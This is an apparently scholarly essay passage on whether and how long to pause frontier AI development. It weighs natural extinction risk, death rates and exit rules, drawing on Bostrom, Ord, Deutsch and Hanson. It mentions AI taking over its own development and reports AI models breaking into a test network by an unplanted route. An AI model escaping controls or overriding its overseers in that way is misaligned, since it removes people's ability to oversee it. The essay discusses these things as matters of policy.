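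Companies could also cheat on a limit based on how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but predict ordinary text badly enough to stay under the limit. They still think a limit would be better than nothing. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, has a more ambitious plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own development.

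### A short wait before deployment

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is once highly capable AI exists, because safety researchers can then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Before that, they have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will still apply. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. In his models, the best pause therefore usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

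He finds a pause relatively attractive when a company that is ahead of its rivals uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no treaty, and it ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, so the pause might end before researchers had used even the most productive period.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have described a much longer wait, which they call the long reflection. In *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first bring existential risk down to a low level and keep it there, then take time to work out what kind of future would be best, and finally try to achieve it. He thinks this order makes sense because some choices, such as redesigning human biology, may be irreversible, and a civilization that is no longer in danger has little reason to hurry.

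The reflection could last for centuries or more. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years. The first stage is essential because humanity would have to survive natural dangers throughout. Even at 1 in 870,000 a year, the lowest of the three natural extinction rates used below, the chance of extinction within a million years is 68 percent. To reflect for that long, humanity would first have to invent much better protection than we have, and perhaps settle other planets.

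### How much natural risk a pause adds

The danger is much smaller for shorter pauses. The table applies the formula 1 − e^(−rT) to three upper limits on the natural extinction rate, based on how long humans and their relatives have already survived.

| Length of pause | At 1 in 870,000 a year | At 1 in 87,000 a year | At 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0011% | 0.011% | 0.071% |
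| 100 years | 0.011% | 0.115% | 0.71% |
| 1,000 years | 0.115% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 years | 1.1% | 11% | 51% |

These figures overstate the added risk because the rates are upper limits and the calculation assumes that, without a pause, people would have removed all natural risk immediately. For a halt to frontier AI alone, the added risk would be lower still, because other research would continue. Delaying superintelligence by about 14 years, until 2040, would add a risk of at most 0.016 percent at the middle rate.

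If extinction is all that matters, a pause is worthwhile when it removes more risk than it adds. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. To offset the risk it adds, a century without any research would have to remove 3 percent of that AI risk at the lowest natural rate and 30 percent at the middle rate. At the highest rate, the halt would add a risk of 0.71 percent, which is more than it could offset by removing the AI risk entirely. With Ord's estimate of 10 percent for AI, removing about 7 percent of the AI risk would be enough even at the highest rate.

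*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) contains an early version of this calculation for a one-year delay. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to bring the risk close to zero. A year's delay would then remove about 1 percentage point of risk. Using Ord's figures, he calculated that the delay would add only 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk, or 0.003 if human-made state risks such as nuclear war and climate change were included.

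McAleese's guess about the benefit could therefore be 300 times too high and the delay would still break even. He concluded that people could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much of this kind of risk, although by his own figures the risk would come to about 3 percent.

Other new technologies could weaken the case for delaying AI. McAleese put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other future inventions at about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's figure for AI. If a friendly superintelligence could remove these dangers, building it first would mean facing only the danger from AI. But 8 percent over a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, far less than the one point he thought a year of safety research would remove. On those numbers, delay makes sense until the research slows down a lot. He also suggested slowing the other dangerous technologies too, which would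 make a long delay safer.

The same comparison shows when to stop waiting. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the background danger of waiting against the danger of deploying advanced AI, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose the AI risk starts at 10 percent and safety research cuts it by a hundredth of its current level each year. If the only background danger is natural extinction, at 1 in 87,000 a year, people should wait about 445 years. If it is 0.1 percent a year, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for human-made risk, the wait falls to about 10 years. The safest length for a pause therefore depends much more on the weapons people already have than on natural threats such as asteroids.

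### Disasters, weapons and ordinary deaths

The table leaves out disasters short of extinction. At past rates, the chance of a disaster that kills 15 percent of humanity is 5 to 12 percent per century. If medical and agricultural research would halve that risk, stopping the research for a century would leave the risk 2.5 to 6 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. The superforecasters gave AI and engineered pathogens together only about a 3 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. A total halt might therefore cause as many disasters of this size as it prevented.

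Past rates may overstate the natural danger, since the superforecasters put the chance that natural disease kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at only 1 percent. The AI specialists considered AI much more dangerous, giving it a 12 percent chance of killing that many. On their figures, even a total halt looks worthwhile if it prevents most of the AI risk. But people who share the specialists' fears would do better to exempt medicine from the halt, because that would remove most of the natural danger and keep most of the halt's benefit.

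Existing nuclear weapons would remain through any of these pauses. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from them works out to about 0.1 percent a century, roughly the same as the risk of natural extinction at the middle rate. A pause adds this risk only if progress would have reduced it. Governments could dismantle their warheads without inventing anything, so a pause would be a good time to negotiate, but halting research would not make them more likely to agree.

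Ordinary deaths are the largest cost for Bostrom. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and even reverse aging. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence at once would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

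(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

This doesn't mean that he would accept a 97 percent risk when waiting could reduce it. In his basic timing model, people should wait until the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where *m₀* is today's yearly death rate of 1 in 40, *m₁* is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. If research halves the danger every year, people should launch when it reaches about 3.4 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes a little over two and a half years. If research removes only a tenth of the danger each year, they should launch after eight months, at a risk of 18.6 percent, because too many people would die during a longer wait.

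That startling amount of risk is acceptable only if we count just the interests of people alive now. Someone who also cared about future generations would wait much longer, since those generations would lose everything in an extinction but little from a delay. In the forum version, Bostrom says he set aside the question of how to minimize existential risk, and that other important factors would affect the best timing. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

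Bostrom's model also gives a reason to continue medical research during a pause. If people expected other advances to cut deaths from aging by 90 percent within five years, they would expect fewer deaths during a 50-year wait than during a 10-year wait at current death rates.

### Could existing AI handle surprises?

Unlike any static society in history, a civilization that paused after advanced AI could keep machines that can do research and use them when it met an unforeseen danger.

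Existing AI systems already do some of this work. The OpenAI models that broke into the British test network found a way in that nobody had planted, and AI can outperform experts at working out why an experiment failed. If a new virus appeared, a more capable successor might design many possible vaccines within days. During a pause on frontier AI, people could keep using the systems they already had, so the pause would hardly weaken civilization's response.

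But responding to a threat takes more than thinking. Bostrom expects medical benefits from AI to arrive slowly, because many treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. A comet six months away would leave no time to build rockets, however quickly a machine designed them. The knowledge that solves a problem may also come from a field that seemed unrelated, as in Deutsch's uranium example. An emergency research program could search many fields at once, but it might need decades of observations that nobody had made.

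After 200 years of a total halt, few people might be able to judge whether an AI's answer was right. Governments would also have to keep any emergency exemption from becoming a way around the halt, since an AI that can design a vaccine may be able to design a virus. Existing AI is therefore a good reason to worry less about a pause of a few decades, provided that people keep watching for dangers, testing treatments and maintaining factories. It is a much weaker reason to accept a halt of a thousand years.

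### Why Deutsch would still object

Deutsch doubts that stopping AI would remove much risk. He told Patel that human brains and computers can run the same programs, given enough speed and memory. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would therefore have no ideas that people couldn't understand. Its hardware might be faster, but people could use the same hardware to speed up their own thinking. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), Deutsch wrote that an unusually creative person can already do enormous harm, and that the battle between good and evil ideas will continue whatever hardware they run on.

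If Deutsch is right, a pause on AI would remove little danger and could easily fail the break-even test. But having the same range of ideas doesn't make two minds equally dangerous. People could in principle understand every move in a cyberattack and still lose to an attacker that makes a thousand moves while they make one. Patel doubted that people could expand their memory and speed so easily, and nobody yet knows how to add a data center's computing power to a brain. Until people can do that, AI could be far more dangerous than they are, even if Deutsch's theory is correct.

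He would also object to relying on existing AI to handle unforeseen dangers. In his view, an AI is either a tool without real creativity or a person. A tool could not produce the new explanations these dangers might require, so people would still have to create them. If it were a person, keeping it idle until an emergency would be a form of slavery. It would also create a new kind of static society, in which some of the most capable thinkers were forbidden to think.

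The first half of this dilemma looks weaker than it used to. A system that finds a way into an unfamiliar network is doing something useful that nobody told it how to do, whether or not Deutsch would call it creative. The second half is harder to dismiss, but it applies only if these systems are people, and many philosophers disagree with Deutsch that creativity would make them people.

Deutsch also told Patel that it is dangerous to make short-term goals serve a long-term one, because a person whose long-term goal is wrong may not find out until it is too late. He was talking about planning a career, but his objection also bears on the long reflection. A civilization that put off its projects until philosophers agreed on the best future would take the same risk for much longer.

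### Does a long reflection mean stagnation?

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) made the best-known case against the idea in *“Long Reflection” Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argued that irreversible change is normal. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the results are so widespread that undoing them would be enormously expensive. A world government would have to interfere in life far more to prevent such change for centuries than to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

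Hanson also doubted that the reflection would end. People would grow up in a world where little happened except discussion, and many would come to see it as the ideal way to live. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision forever, and humanity would stagnate permanently without anyone having chosen that outcome.

Ord wants people to be confident about the general direction before each step that could permanently fix a large part of the future, but he doesn't ask them to settle every moral question first. Science, art and ordinary life could go on in the meantime. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, considers a full long reflection unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate through a "morally exploratory world", in which different societies try different ways of living and better ideas tend to spread. He acknowledges the paradox that people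 might have to make some institutions permanent to keep everything else open.

This is a good reply to the charge of stagnation, but it leaves open how to decide which steps are irreversible. The contraceptive pill changed families and careers in ways that no government could have undone 40 years later, and it didn't look like a decision about humanity's future when it went on sale. If a long reflection allows inventions like that, people's values will keep changing while they reflect. If it forbids them, Hanson's criticism applies in full. MacAskill's version is hardly a pause, because people would accept the change and try to steer it. Deutsch could probably accept that version.

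### Getting out of a pause

Bostrom also warns that a shorter pause may become a "de facto permaban" because each day, it seems better to launch the next day. He compares this to a swimmer who wants to swim but keeps putting off getting into cold water. The pause could keep being extended even if the decision-makers are consistent. If they are always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting, then by the time the first group is old, another group with its own reasons for delay will have replaced them.

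The chance of a permanent halt can easily matter more than all the natural risk in the table. If a 20-year pause cut the extinction risk from AI from 10 to 5 percent, natural extinction risk at the middle rate would offset only 0.02 percentage points of that gain. But if permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, a 5 percent chance that the pause never ends would offset nearly all of it.

The rule for ending a pause therefore matters a great deal. Suppose ten governments run a pause, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing to end it when the time comes. If any of them can veto the end, the chance that the pause ends on time is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If the pause instead lapses unless all ten renew it, it will almost certainly end, but it may end too early. If each government has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing to renew while the danger is still serious,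 the chance that the pause ends too early is about 65 percent.

A pause could be worse than no pause, depending on how it ends. If companies keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause, they may be able to build far more powerful AI as soon as it ends. Bostrom thinks such a sudden jump would be riskier than steady progress, because people would have had no practice with the systems in between. Some countries might also continue development during the pause, in secret or under a national security exemption, and militaries would then control the most advanced work.

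### What each argument asks of a pause

Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* implies that people should use a pause to make the world less vulnerable. If they resume research after 50 years with the same institutions and defenses, they will only have delayed the same dangerous discovery. A useful pause would produce something that makes the next discovery less dangerous, such as a reliable way to monitor AI, air filters in public buildings, or a treaty with inspectors. OpenAI's proposal rightly makes each step depend on safeguards rather than a date, but it is incomplete until someone outside the labs can check whether the safeguards work.

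Deutsch's argument implies that people should never stop criticizing the pause or solving problems during it. They would need to be free to call it a mistake, publish evidence of its harm and campaign to end it. Doctors and engineers would need to be able to work on a new problem without first proving that it belonged on an approved list. He would also want laboratories to be able to challenge the safety standard itself.

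A narrow pause can meet both demands. The scientists who warned about mirror life published their reasons, other scientists have argued about which research to restrict, and almost all biological research has continued. A pause on frontier AI could work similarly if labs released enough evidence for outsiders to dispute the thresholds.

The two demands conflict when people can't explain a danger without spreading it. In Bostrom's story of easily made nuclear bombs, the government bans most nuclear physics and can't say why. Physicists who criticized the ban would be doing what Deutsch thinks a healthy society needs, but better criticism would lead them to discover the bomb sooner.
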